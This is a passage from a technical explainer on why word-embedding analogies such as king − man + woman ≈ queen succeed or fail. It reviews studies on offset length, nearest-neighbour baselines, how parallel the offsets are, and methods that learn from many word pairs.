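Fournier and colleagues reject this explanation. They argue first that offsets within a relation have similar lengths, so if queen − king is long enough to lead from *king* to *queen*, woman − man should be too. They also replaced the real target with the sum itself, as if the two offsets were identical, and split the resulting score into a part due to the source word and a part due to the offset. The two parts were about equal, which means that the offsets are about as long as the word vectors. In the real data, the offset's part is much smaller. Length cannot account for that, so the reason must be that the offsets are not parallel enough.

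The offset between two word vectors can be far from zero even when the words are closely related. If both vectors have length one and their cosine is c, the offset has length √(2 − 2c). At a cosine of 0.9, the offset is 0.45 long, nearly half the length of a word vector. The cosine would have to be 0.995 for the offset to shrink to a tenth of a word vector's length. In Church's table, *king* and *kings* have a cosine of 0.71, so the offset between them is 0.76 long.

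People may have thought of offsets as small because paired words are close compared with other words. In 300 dimensions, most pairs of directions are nearly perpendicular, so the endpoints of two unit vectors are usually about 1.41 apart. *Queen* is 0.84 from *king*, closer than almost every other word, but that distance is still most of a vector's length. Flat drawings with short parallel arrows don't show this. Fournier and colleagues attach a warning to their own two-dimensional diagram because it cannot easily show both that words are close neighbours and that their offsets are as long as the word vectors.

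In the worked example, the sum ends up 37 degrees from *king*, which is a long way given that *kings* is 45 degrees from *king*. But the angle to *queen* shrinks only from 49 degrees to 45, so most of that movement is in directions that do not lead to *queen*. Fournier and colleagues conclude more generally that when an unrestricted search returns the source word, the sum has moved away from it but not towards any particular word. In terms of the halfway condition, the sum has not got halfway to any other word in the vocabulary.

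Rogers and colleagues themselves report an experiment that is hard to reconcile with the offset having only a very small effect. They asked for the word that is to *marry* as *reacquire* is to *acquire*, then repeated the question with nine other verb pairs, such as *tell* and *retell*, keeping *marry* and the correct answer, *remarry*, the same. With input words excluded, the ten questions produced six different top answers, including *fiancée*, *eloped*, *marries* and *marrying*, and only *apply* and *reapply* led to *remarry*. If the offset hardly mattered, the top answer should have stayed the same. Rogers and colleagues concluded that the offset differs from pair to pair, which is close to what Fournier and colleagues later argued.

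They also found that the offset method becomes less accurate as the target gets further from the source word, and they took this as a sign that offsets are small. But the same pattern would appear with large offsets, because the target's score includes its similarity to the source word. A distant target therefore starts with a lower score than a near one, however far the offset moves the sum.

Changing the offset's length and direction one at a time helps to separate their effects. If woman − man were stretched to the length of queen − king without changing its direction, *king* would still lead, by 0.04 before division. If instead it kept its length but pointed exactly from *king* to *queen*, *queen* would lead by 0.22. The shorter length does lower *queen*'s score relative to *king*'s in this example, but the direction matters much more.

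This favours the explanation of Fournier and colleagues, with two reservations. They measured the lengths in the Google News vectors, while Schluter used GloVe, where the balance could be different. They also averaged over whole relations, and some individual pairs are close enough for Linzen's condition to hold. For those pairs, the offset may contribute little to a correct answer, as Linzen argued, even if offsets are not small in general.

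### What a failed test rules out

If the program returns *king*, then *queen* is not the nearest word to the sum, and the literal claim is false for those vectors. The offsets from *man* to *woman* and from *king* to *queen* also can't be identical. If they are equal in length, the cosine of the angle between them can't be above 0.5.

Offsets can have a good deal in common and still stay under that ceiling, so returning *king* is not evidence that they have nothing in common. Two random directions in 300 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.06 of zero, and the 0.44 in the worked example is far above that. The common part may not be gender, however, because word vectors are not distributed randomly, and other patterns in the vocabulary can make offsets point in similar directions.

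The outcome also depends on how much of the offset the method adds. The idea of a shared direction does not require adding woman − man exactly once. With the same six cosines, adding it one and a half times would put *queen* ahead of *king* by 0.66 to 0.65 without changing the offset's direction.

The reversed question, "*King* is to *queen* as *man* is to what?", uses the same four words and the same two offsets, at the same angle of 64 degrees. The sum is now man − king + queen, and its cosine similarity, calculated from the six cosines, is 0.76 with *woman* and 0.75 with *man*, so the correct answer narrowly beats the source word. This happens because the sum has to get halfway from *man* to *woman*, which is a shorter distance than halfway from *king* to *queen*, and the offset being added is the longer of the two. A relation whose target words lie close to their source words can therefore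 do better on the unrestricted test than one whose words lie further apart, even if its offsets are no more parallel.

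## How much of the score can be had without the offset?

For plural nouns, most of the score can be had without the offset. Linzen answered 70% of the plural questions in the Google set by returning the source word's nearest neighbour, without using the example pair. Rogers and colleagues report that the full offset method added only about ten points. The nearest-neighbour shortcut did poorly for superlatives such as *bad* and *worst*. Depending on the relation, a high score can therefore mean that the offset works or only that paired words are close together.

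### Removing parts of the sum

Each of Linzen's controls drops or changes one part of king − man + woman and measures how many questions the program still gets right. If a control does almost as well as the full method, the part it dropped or changed contributed little. All of the controls keep the exclusion rule.

| Control | Sum for the king question |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour of b | king |
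| Ignoring a | king + woman |
| Opposite direction | king + man − woman |

The nearest-neighbour baseline gets a question right whenever the target is the word closest to the source, whether or not the offsets are parallel. The baseline that ignores *a* (here *man*) finds a word similar to both *king* and *woman*, so a right answer is not evidence about how *woman* differs from *man*. The opposite-direction control subtracts the offset instead of adding it, which moves *banana* away from the plural. If *bananas* still ranks first, the direction of the offset cannot be the reason.

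Linzen ran these controls on three sets of skip-gram vectors. He trained them on the same text and varied only the number of context words on each side. He published the offset method's score and its lead over two of the controls, and subtracting gives the controls' own scores:

| Context words per side | Offset method | Nearest neighbour of b | Ignoring a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 11% | 12% |
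| 5 | 60% | 24% | 31% |
| 10 | 58% | 25% | 32% |

With five words of context, the nearest neighbour alone gets 24% of the questions right, which is two fifths of the score with the full offset. Adding a* (*woman*) raises this by 7 points, and then subtracting a (*man*) raises it by another 29. So most of the improvement comes from using the difference between the two example words.

The vectors trained on two words of context rank last on the usual score but have the largest lead over both controls. Linzen takes this lead as the most evidence for consistent offsets. The overall scores also hide differences between relations. The two-word vectors scored higher than the ten-word vectors on verb forms such as *decrease* and *decreases* (70% against 44%), but lower on American cities and their states (42% against 68%).

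On plurals, the program scored 45% in the opposite-direction control, 70% when it didn't move, and about 80% when it moved in the right direction. The direction matters, but many plurals are so close to their singulars that even a move in the wrong direction doesn't bring another word closer.

The offset method also beat these baselines in all 14 relations, though sometimes only narrowly. In *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016) found further evidence that offsets carry information. When they replaced the single offset with the average over many pairs of the same relation, the accuracy of their skip-gram vectors on the Google set rose from 67% to 78%, averaged over relations. Averaging would not have helped if the offsets were only noise.

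Researchers still use the nearest-neighbour control. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) lists it among its analogy methods as SimilarToB. In the paper's worked example, king : man :: queen : ?, the method returns the word closest to *man*, whereas Linzen's version would return the word closest to *queen*.

### Reversing the question

Linzen also swapped the two words within each pair. "*Man* is to *woman* as *king* is to what?" becomes "*woman* is to *man* as *queen* is to what?", and the right answer becomes *king*. If the test measured only how parallel the offsets are, the swap should make no difference, because both offsets flip and the angle between them stays the same. The similarity between source and target also stays the same.

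The comparison between the target and the source word therefore gives the same result in both directions. A change in accuracy must come from how many other words lie near the new target and the new sum.

Reversing the questions lowered accuracy in most relations, by 11 points on average. Accuracy on American cities and states dropped from 69% to 17%. Linzen points out that many cities share a state, so the offsets of two city-state pairs are unlikely to match exactly. A simpler reason may be that the reversed question has several good answers, such as Houston, Dallas and Austin for Texas, but the test accepts only one. Neither explanation applies to the common capitals, where accuracy fell from 90% to 53%, because each country has one capital.

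The nearest-neighbour baseline helps to explain the drop. Linzen reversed the questions for the baseline too, and the offset method tended to lose accuracy on the same relations as the baseline. The correlation between the changes was 0.72, which accounts for about half of the variation between relations. But it rests on only 14 relations, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.9, so the link is probably real but its strength is uncertain.

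### Accuracy falls with distance

Rogers and colleagues approached the question from the other side. They kept the full offset method and sorted the BATS questions by how similar the source and target words are. These are some of their results, with LRCos, the method that learns from many example pairs, for comparison:

| Similarity of source and target | GloVe, offset method | word2vec, offset method | word2vec, LRCos |
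|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.3 | 7.1% | 1.7% | 9.0% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 17.3% | 6.3% | 43.2% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 29.7% | 27.2% | 67.4% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 56.2% | 57.8% | 87.3% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 77.3% | 78.1% | 91.1% |

With word2vec, the offset method gets at most about 6% of questions right when the similarity between the starting word and the answer is below 0.5, and more than half of all BATS questions are in that range. *King* and *queen* have a similarity of 0.65 in the same Google News vectors, which puts them in a group where the method gets 58% right.

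The pattern also holds when questions are sorted by neighbour rank. In 38% of the word2vec questions, the source word was among the target's ten nearest neighbours, and accuracy on these was 58%. In another 43%, it was at least 90 places away, and accuracy was 2%. Rogers and colleagues' appendix shows that the 38% is a share of all questions, although their text describes nearly 40% as the share of *successful* questions whose words were that close. Together, the shares and accuracies imply that about 85% of word2vec's correct answers, and 74% of GloVe's, came from questions with the source word among the ten nearest neighbours, so nearness matters more than the paper's wording suggests.

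Their text also misprints GloVe's accuracy by type of relation, as 0.59% for inflection, 0.26% for world knowledge and 0.08% for word formation. These are fractions with a percent sign added. The appendix has 59.5%, 26.3% and 8.2%.

Sorting word pairs by similarity cannot show that nearness causes the offset method's success. Inflected forms such as *student* and *students* are close together, but they may also differ in a more regular way than, say, an animal and its shelter, and both properties would raise accuracy among close pairs. Linzen's controls are better evidence because they remove the offset and keep the nearness. LRCos also does worse on distant pairs, but at similarities between 0.4 and 0.5 it still answers 43% of the word2vec questions correctly, against 6% for the offset method. So the vectors often contain the information needed to answer when the offset method fails on such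 a pair.

Rogers and colleagues also found that accuracy was higher for targets in crowded regions, where they measured crowding by the target's similarity to its fifth-nearest neighbour. With GloVe, accuracy rose from 11% in their second-lowest well-filled group to 44% in their second-highest. They call this result counter-intuitive, and it does not fit the idea that a target is easier to hit when it has few close neighbours.

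 One possible reason is that a verb's other forms crowd around it, and verb forms are among the easier questions.

Choosing a nearby word earns points on plural questions but can give wrong answers on others, a problem Drozd and colleagues call the "nearest-neighbor trap". When the question was which word is to *bird* as *class* is to *student*, the offset method returned *birds* instead of *flock*. When the question was Bach's occupation, it tended to return another composer's name, since Bach's nearest neighbours were Haydn and Schubert in one set of vectors and Handel and Beethoven in another.

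### Measuring the offset's share in bits

*On the Information Content of Predictions in Word Analogy Tests* (Montalvão, 2022) treats each question as a guessing game with two hints. The first hint is that the answer is near the source word, and the second is the offset. One bit of information halves the number of candidates, so a player with no hints needs 18.6 bits to identify the answer in GloVe's vocabulary of 400,000 words.

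To estimate how much each hint helps, Montalvão used the rank of the right answer. An answer in fifth place, for example, counts as a choice among nine equally likely words, because fifth is the middle of nine. Averaging over the questions, with a small correction for bias, gives the bits still missing and an equivalent accuracy:

| Google relation | Nearness only | With the offset | Bits from nearness | Bits from the offset |
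|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 30.1% | 68.5% | 16.9 | 1.2 |
| Plurals | 42.4% | 59.5% | 17.4 | 0.5 |
| Comparatives | 17.4% | 68.9% | 16.1 | 2.0 |
| Superlatives | 1.3% | 46.6% | 12.4 | 5.1 |

Montalvão concludes that nearness matters far more than the offset and that accuracy exaggerates the offset's role. On the gender questions, the offset more than doubles the accuracy but supplies only 1.2 bits of information, compared with 16.9 from nearness. On the dictionary relations in BATS, the offset doubles the number of candidates instead of reducing it.

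However, this comparison understates the offset's contribution. Most of the 16.9 bits rule out unrelated words like *carburettor* and *Tuesday*. After that, only 1.7 bits remain, and the offset supplies 1.2 of them, or about 70%. By the same calculation, it supplies about 40% of what remains for plurals and about 80% for superlatives. A perfect gender hint might not supply much more, since knowing that the answer is feminine roughly halves the candidates, which is one bit. Montalvão's simplified model also predicts about one bit for an offset.

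### The controls applied to king and queen

Before any arithmetic, *queen* is the second-nearest neighbour of *king*, after *kings*, in both the Google News vectors and Rasa's fastText list.

Church's similarities make it possible to run Linzen's controls on this question. The table gives each candidate's score before division by the length of the sum, so scores are comparable only within a column:

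| Candidate | king | king + woman | king − man + woman | king + man − woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| queen | 0.65 | **0.97** | **0.80** | 0.50 |
| kings | **0.71** | 0.77 | 0.59 | **0.83** |
| monarch | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| princess | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| crown prince | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| prince | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| sultan | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

The nearest-neighbour baseline returns *kings*, the plural of an input word, and ranks *queen* second. If the exclusion rule also covered other forms of the input words, the program would return *queen* without any offset.

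Among these candidates, *queen* also scores highest on *king* + *woman*, with *man* left out. Its lead over the runner-up is then 0.05, compared with 0.10 when *man* is subtracted. Church listed only the ten best answers to the full question, so a word outside the list that is very close to *woman*, such as *girl*, might score higher on *king* + *woman*. Still, the figures suggest that subtracting *man* may not be necessary to get *queen*.

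When the offset is reversed, *queen* drops to sixth place at best, behind *kings* and four other words for rulers and princes. In many plural questions, by contrast, the right answer still comes first with the offset reversed. The direction from *man* to *woman* does raise *queen* relative to the masculine candidates.

Without the offset, *queen* is the only feminine word among *king*'s ten nearest neighbours. Adding the offset raises the number of feminine words in the top ten to four, counting the plural *queens*, but the other six are still masculine or neutral.

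### How typical is the example?

Male-female pairs are unusual among semantic relations. Finley, Farmer and Pakhomov (2017), in *What Analogies Reveal about Word Vectors and their Compositionality*, combined four test collections into 152,251 questions on 147 relations and used them to test word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia. They scored each answer by the reciprocal of its rank.

Their baseline is the right answer's rank among the neighbours of b or of a*, whichever is better. A real program could not use this baseline, because choosing the better of the two requires knowing the answer. This advantage makes the baseline harder to beat, so the gains they report are, if anything, underestimates.

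On average, the offset method beat the baseline by 0.42 for relations between named things such as countries and capitals, by 0.35 for inflection and by 0.11 for word formation. For the 95 relations between the meanings of ordinary words, the average gain was zero. Finley and colleagues found only one clear exception in that group, the male-female relation, which includes the classic example. They suspect this relation does well because English pronouns agree with a noun's gender, much as verbs agree in number.

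| Relation | Baseline | Offset method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, common capitals | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Google, gender | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.32 |
| BATS, male-female | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Google, plurals | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.13 |

Google's gender questions have the third-highest score of all 147 relations, but they also have the third-highest baseline and rank only 26th by gain. This is partly because a baseline of 0.62 leaves little room for improvement. The offset method achieves over four fifths of the gain still possible on these questions, compared with about a third on the BATS pairs, which leave much more room. The king question's score rises from 0.5 to 1 in the Google News vectors, a larger gain than the average for either set.

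The choice of word pairs greatly affects the score, even when the vectors are the same. With the Google News vectors, Church got 85% on the 23 gender pairs of the Google set, and the right answer was among the top ten 97% of the time. Contessi and colleagues used a version of those vectors cut down to about 300,000 words and compiled 57 man-woman pairs of their own, such as *actor* and *actress*. The offset method scored 39% on these pairs, against 79% for capitals and 81% for comparatives.

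Some of that shortfall comes from how Contessi and colleagues built the test. Their list includes gender-neutral words such as *teacher*, whose source and target are the same word, and they also paired each example with itself. The exclusion rule makes both kinds of question impossible to answer. Pairing examples with themselves accounts for less than two points, but the effect of the gender-neutral pairs is unknown because they don't report how many there were.

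Church also tested the program on 190 analogies from real SAT tests, the kind of question the format came from. One example was "*audacious* is to *boldness* as *sanctimonious* is to *hypocrisy*". The program had to supply the last word from its whole vocabulary, whereas students choose from five options. It got 1% right, and the correct word was among its top twenty answers only 10% of the time.

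## Are the differences between paired words parallel?

The differences between paired words are only loosely parallel, not constant as Mikolov and colleagues assumed. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (Fournier and Dunbar, 2021) reports that the differences between related words tend to be closer to perpendicular than to parallel, though they are more parallel than the differences between wrongly matched words. *Geometry and Analogies* (2019) likewise found nearly parallel differences in a handful of cases but not in general, especially when the vectors are long.

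### Choosing the answer by direction alone

The simplest test is the direction-only rule of Levy and Goldberg, which ignores how far the answer is from the source word:

answer = the word x with the highest cos(x − b, a* − a).

With skip-gram vectors, this rule and the offset method scored as follows:

| Test | Offset method | Direction alone |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 62.7% | 14.5% |
| MSR | 54.0% | 9.3% |
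| SemEval | 38.5% | 44.8% |

With count-based vectors, the direction-only rule got less than 1% of the Google and MSR questions right.

The reason is easiest to see by writing g for woman − man and expanding the cosine:

cos(x − king, g) = (x · g − king · g) / (‖x − king‖ ‖g‖).

The numerator measures how much more feminine x is than *king*. The denominator penalises distance from *king*, but only mildly. *Queen* is 0.84 from *king* and a completely unrelated word is 1.41 away, so the unrelated word scores higher if its gain in femininity is more than 1.7 times that of *queen*. No unrelated word could outscore *queen* under the offset method, because *queen* scores 0.80 before division and a word with no similarity to *king* can score at most 0.68, the length of the offset.

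*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar problem with the pair *he* and *she*. For the vast majority of starting words, the best match was *her*, because the biggest difference between *her* and a random word is that *her* is much more feminine.

The SemEval test shows that direction is still informative. For each of its 79 relations, the program ranks a few dozen given pairs by how well they fit, rather than searching the vocabulary. For example, it scores how well *wife* and *ring* match *king* and *crown*. The words in each pair are already related, so ignoring distance does no harm, and the direction-only rule beats the offset method here. According to Levy and Goldberg, Mikolov and colleagues also used this rule for SemEval but didn't mention it in their paper.

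Drozd and colleagues later got better results from the direction-only rule on the Google set, scoring 29% with skip-gram vectors and 34% with GloVe, but the offset method scored 75% and 80% with the same vectors. Fournier and colleagues point out that such failures cannot show whether the offsets are parallel, because the right answer's offset may be more parallel than chance would produce without being the most parallel in the whole vocabulary.

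### Ten pairs, one right answer

Rogers and colleagues got *remarry* from only one of the ten verb pairs that they tried as examples for *marry*. These are the full results, where the scores are cosine similarities with the sum:

| Example pair | Top answer | Its score | Score of *remarry* |
|---|---|---|---|
| acquire, reacquire | fiancée | 0.54 | under 0.51 |
| tell, retell | betrothed | 0.51 | 0.49 |
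| engage, reengage | eloped | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| appear, reappear | marries | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| establish, reestablish | marries | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| invest, reinvest | marries | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| adjust, readjust | marrying | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| arrange, rearrange | marrying | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| discover, rediscover | marrying | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| apply, reapply | remarry | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The margins are small, from 0.01 to 0.10. Even the one success, with *apply* and *reapply*, was partly luck. *Remarry* scored higher in three of the failures (0.55, 0.57 and 0.55), but it came first in the success because the other candidates scored lower.

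Rogers and colleagues see no reason to expect the differences to be closer to parallel. Repetition may show up in text through words such as *again*, but not equally for every verb. Still, this is only one question about word formation, a category where the offset method does poorly anyway. Judging a whole relation requires an average over many pairs and a baseline for comparison.

### Offset concentration and pairing consistency

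Fournier and colleagues proposed a measure for each. Offset concentration is the average. They scale each pair's offset to length one, so that

oᵢ = (aᵢ* − aᵢ) / ‖aᵢ* − aᵢ‖,

and then average the cosine similarity over all pairs of different offsets in the relation:

concentration = [1 / (N(N − 1))] Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ oᵢ · oⱼ,

where N is the number of word pairs. The result is 1 if all the offsets are parallel and about 0 if they have nothing to do with each other.

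Pairing consistency compares the true pairs with wrong ones. The source words stay in place while the program shuffles the target words among them, so that *France* might go with *Beijing* and *China* with *Ottawa*. The program then calculates the similarities between the shuffled offsets and asks how often a similarity from the true set is higher than one from the shuffled set. This fraction is the area under the curve, or AUC, a standard measure of how well two groups of numbers separate. Averaging over 50 shuffles gives

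consistency = (1/50) Σₛ AUC(true similarities, similarities in shuffle s).

A score of 0.5 means the true pairs are no more parallel than the shuffled ones, and a score of 1 means every true similarity is higher than every shuffled one.

Suppose a relation has three word pairs, whose offsets have pairwise similarities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and that one shuffle gives 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The concentration is the average of the true similarities, 0.37. The true similarity is higher in eight of the nine possible comparisons between a true similarity and a shuffled one, so this shuffle contributes 8/9, or 0.89, to the consistency score. A BATS relation with all 50 pairs has 1,225 true similarities and 1,225 in each shuffle.

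### How wrong pairs can be parallel

The shuffled baseline matters because offsets can be parallel even when the pairs are wrong. If all the countries lie in one region of the space and all the capitals in another, any line from a country to a capital runs in roughly the same direction.

A toy example with two countries shows how this works. Let the first number in each vector be 0 for a country and 2 for a capital, and let the other numbers stand for places. Suppose first that each capital shares its country's place:

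France = (0, 1, 0), Paris = (2, 1, 0)

China = (0, 0, 1), Beijing = (2, 0, 1).

Both true offsets are (2, 0, 0), so their cosine is 1. If the capitals are swapped, the offsets become (2, −1, 1) and (2, 1, −1), and the cosine drops to 0.33. Now suppose instead that *Paris* and *Beijing* each have a place number of their own, which no country shares. Nothing then connects *Paris* to *France* rather than to *China*:

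| | Cosine for right pairs | Cosine for wrong pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals share their country's place | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Capitals have unrelated places | 0.67 | 0.67 |

In the second row, the offsets are fairly parallel, but only because there is a gap between the two groups. If the gap were d instead of 2, the cosine would be d² / (d² + 2), which approaches 1 as d grows. For a large d, concentration would be high and pairing consistency would be 0.5.

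Schluter argues that training word vectors does not require the pairs to match. Training might put *Dane*, *Frenchman* and *Spaniard* in one group and *Danish*, *French* and *Spanish* in another. Swapping the vectors of *Dane* and *Frenchman* would leave the average similarity within their group unchanged, but it would ruin the analogies. This argument leaves out similarity between the groups. *Dane* presumably shares more neighbours with *Danish*, such as *Copenhagen*, than *Frenchman* does, and that should pull the right pairs somewhat closer together.

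### Results for true and wrong pairs

Fournier and colleagues measured how far the pairs match in practice, using BATS and the Google News vectors. As well as shuffling the pairs within each relation, they combined source words from one relation with target words from another, such as singular nouns with past-tense verbs, and replaced the source words, the target words or both with random words. The table gives the offset concentration for each kind of set, and the last row gives the pairing consistency of the true pairs:

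| Word pairs | Inflection | Word formation | Dictionary relations | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True pairs | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.031 | 0.198 |
| Shuffled within the relation | 0.111 | 0.088 | 0.015 | 0.170 |
| Mismatched, same type | 0.147 | 0.120 | 0.093 | 0.260 |
| Mismatched, different types | 0.175 | 0.173 | 0.134 | 0.223 |
| Random source words | 0.090 | 0.075 | 0.069 | 0.204 |
| Random target words | 0.063 | 0.060 | 0.059 | 0.137 |
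| **Pairing consistency, true pairs** | **0.851** | **0.679** | **0.539** | **0.559** |

When both words in each pair were random, the concentration was 0.000. All the wrongly paired sets had a pairing consistency within 0.001 of 0.5, the expected value.

Even for inflection, the average angle between two offsets is about 73 degrees. But the true pairs are clearly more parallel than the shuffled ones, and the similarity between two true offsets exceeds that between two shuffled offsets 85% of the time. For world knowledge, such as which capital belongs to which country or which sound to which animal, this happens only 56% of the time. Shuffling those pairs lowers the concentration only from 0.198 to 0.170, so about six sevenths of it doesn't depend on pairing the words correctly.

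In every relation type except inflection, some sets of mismatched pairs have more concentrated offsets than the true pairs. Fournier and colleagues suggest that mismatched groups of words may lie further apart, which has the same effect as a larger gap in the toy example. Parallel offsets alone therefore do not show that the vectors encode a relation.

Pairing consistency also ranks relations and vectors differently from the standard analogy test:

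| Vectors | Inflection | Word formation | Dictionary relations | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.851 | 0.679 | 0.539 | 0.559 |
| GloVe | 0.860 | 0.710 | 0.550 | 0.623 |
| dict2vec | 0.700 | 0.630 | 0.534 | 0.628 |
| Numberbatch | 0.924 | 0.805 | 0.552 | 0.674 |

Numberbatch comes first in all four types, although its standard accuracy on inflection is 36%, against 69% for word2vec. Word2vec scores higher on world knowledge than on word formation in the standard test (20% against 16%), but lower on pairing consistency. Fournier and colleagues attribute the higher analogy scores for world knowledge to its words falling into separate groups.

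Pairing consistency depends partly on how close the paired words are. In the toy example, the right pairs were more parallel because *Paris* shared its place with *France*, which also made the two words closer. When two words differ in little besides their group, the difference between the groups makes up most of the offset. Fournier and colleagues noticed that relations with closer pairs tend to have higher consistency. This is a smaller problem than the one in the analogy test, where a close pair can succeed even if its offset points the wrong way.

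### How close is one offset to the average?

The concentration of 0.295 comes from comparing offsets with each other. If the offsets share a direction but each also contains something specific to its own pair, both specific parts lower the similarity when two offsets are compared. Comparing each offset with the average direction gives a higher figure, and Fournier and colleagues show how to convert one figure into the other.

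Let m be the average of the N unit offsets. Its squared length is the sum of all their dot products divided by N². That sum has N terms equal to 1, where an offset meets itself, and N(N − 1) terms that average to the concentration C. The mean cosine between the offsets and the direction of m turns out to equal the length of m, which gives

mean cosine = √(1/N + C(N − 1)/N).

With 50 pairs, the average concentrations for word2vec convert roughly as follows:

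| Relation type | Concentration | Mean cosine with the average direction |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 0.295 | 0.56 |
| World knowledge | 0.198 | 0.46 |
| Word formation | 0.156 | 0.42 |
| Dictionary relations | 0.031 | 0.22 |
| Unrelated offsets | 0 | 0.14 |

The last row is not zero because each offset is compared with an average that includes it. Fifty unrelated offsets would still have a mean cosine of 0.14 with their average, and ten would have 0.32. A figure such as 0.22 is therefore weaker evidence of parallel offsets than it seems.

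The square of the cosine gives the share of an offset's squared length that lies along the average direction. For inflection, this share is about 31%, so more than two thirds of a typical offset's squared length lies in other directions.

### The male-female pairs

Each score above is an average over ten relations, so there is no separate figure for gender. In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) measured gender separately with the same Google News vectors. They used ten pairs common in research on gender bias: *she* and *he*, *her* and *his*, *woman* and *man*, *Mary* and *John*, *herself* and *himself*, *daughter* and *son*, *mother* and *father*, *gal* and *guy*, *girl* and *boy*, and *female* and *male*.

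The offsets of these pairs have an average cosine of 0.5 with each other, far above the 0.295 for inflection. For 100,000 random sets of four words, the average was 0.00, with a standard deviation of 0.09. If the 0.5 includes each pair's comparison with itself, which is unclear from the description, the average for different pairs would be 0.44, which happens to match the cosine between the two offsets in the worked example for *king* and *queen*. Zhang and colleagues also report a cosine of 0.77 between *man* and *woman*, the value assumed in that example.

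Male-female offsets are therefore much more alike than chance would explain. With ten pairs, a concentration of 0.5 means a typical offset has a cosine of 0.74 with the average direction. But these are some of the most plainly gendered words in English, and three of the ten pairs are forms of the same pronouns. The offsets for pairs such as *actor* and *actress* might be less parallel.

The comparison with random words also doesn't test whether correct pairing matters. A wrong pair such as *father* and *girl* still goes from male to female, so its offset would probably be fairly parallel to the others. That would be consistent with a gender direction, but the demonstration is meant to show more than that. To get *queen* instead of *princess* or *duchess*, the program has to find the feminine word that matches *king*, and a general difference between male and female words does not identify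 it.

An average angle of about 60 degrees also matters in practice. Zhang and colleagues classified 320 professions as leaning male or female by which way their vectors pointed along man − woman, then did the same with king − queen. The classification reversed for 91 professions, or 28%. None would have changed if the two directions were identical, and about half would have if they were unrelated. For words spread evenly in all directions, the share that changes equals the angle divided by 180 degrees, so 28% would correspond to about 51 degrees. Professions are not spread evenly, so this is only a rough check, but it agrees with the direct measurement that the two directions are related and far from identical.

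### Why the drawings look so convincing

Many readers know the parallel arrows from plots, such as the one of countries and capitals in the second word2vec paper. To plot vectors of hundreds of numbers in two dimensions, researchers often use principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the chosen words vary most, then the direction with the most remaining variation, and uses these two as the axes.

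Schluter objects that PCA plots of countries and their capitals produce parallel lines almost by construction. If someone applies PCA only to these words, and the two groups lie apart, the direction of greatest variation runs from one group to the other. Every line from a country to its capital then points in much the same direction, and the lines would look similar even if the capitals were shuffled.

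When the toy example is extended to ten countries and ten capitals with unrelated places, the offsets are 48 degrees apart in the full space. On a PCA plot, the lines would typically tilt only about 9 degrees from the horizontal, because the plot keeps the whole gap between countries and capitals but discards most of the differences within each group.

Applying PCA to the whole vocabulary does not help either. The two axes are then the directions in which the word vectors vary most overall, and the offsets of a real relation could be nearly perpendicular to the plane of the plot. As Schluter says, the plot would show the relation only by chance.

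### Learning from many pairs

One pair's offset contains much besides the relation. Drozd and colleagues give the example of *queen*, which is also the name of a band and so appears in many contexts where *king* does not. They tried two ways of learning a relation from many pairs instead of one. For each BATS question, the program could learn from 48 of the relation's 50 pairs. These are the results with skip-gram vectors:

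| Method | Inflection | Word formation | Dictionary relations | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction alone, one pair | 14.9% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 12.4% |
| Offset method, one pair | 61.0% | 11.2% | 9.1% | 26.5% |
| Average offset | 69.8% | 15.2% | 9.6% | 34.6% |
| LRCos | 87.2% | 45.6% | 15.4% | 43.6% |

The first of their methods adds the average offset to the source word. Averaging partly cancels the peculiarities of individual pairs and keeps what the pairs share. The average offset equals the average of the target words minus the average of the source words, so it is the same however the words are paired. The method's success therefore shows that the two groups differ in a consistent way and that the right target is often the nearest member of its group, but it is not evidence that individual offsets are parallel.

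LRCos drops the offset altogether. It trains a classifier, a program that sorts items into groups, to recognise target words. For the gender relation, the feminine words serve as positive examples, while the masculine words and an equal number of random words serve as negative ones. Each candidate x then gets the score

score(x) = P(x belongs to the target group) × cos(x, b).

With this formula, the method needs no exclusion rule. *King* has a cosine of 1 with itself, but the classifier is trained to give masculine words a low probability of being in the feminine group. If that probability were 5% for *king* and 90% for *queen*, *king* would score 0.05 and *queen* 0.59.

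The classifier uses logistic regression, which multiplies each number in a word's vector by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Geometrically, it finds one direction and judges each word by its position along it. With about 144 training words and vectors of several hundred numbers, it can nearly always separate its own training examples. But the target words in the questions were not among those examples, so the scores reflect more than this. On word-formation questions, LRCos got four times as many right as the offset method, so the vectors must contain a good deal of regular information that a single offset misses.

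This kind of direction separates a group of words from the rest, which is a weaker property than parallel differences between word pairs. LRCos still relies on closeness to choose a word within the group, and sometimes it chooses the wrong one. Given the task of finding the word that is to *happen* as *asks* is to *ask*, it returned *realizes*, which has the right ending but belongs to the wrong verb. The method also needs the target words to form a recognisable group. Synonyms such as *car* and *automobile* or *loyal* and *faithful* do not, so Rogers and colleagues consider such relations beyond what the method can handle.

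## Why would word differences line up at all?

Word2vec and GloVe fit vectors to counts of how often words appear near each other. Neither is trained to make the offsets between vectors parallel, so any parallelism must come from regularities in those counts. The usual explanation is that the words found near "man" and "woman" differ in much the same way as the words found near "king" and "queen".

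### From ratios to parallelograms

Write p(w | x) for the probability that a word near x is w. GloVe's makers conjectured that an analogy holds when, for every context word w,

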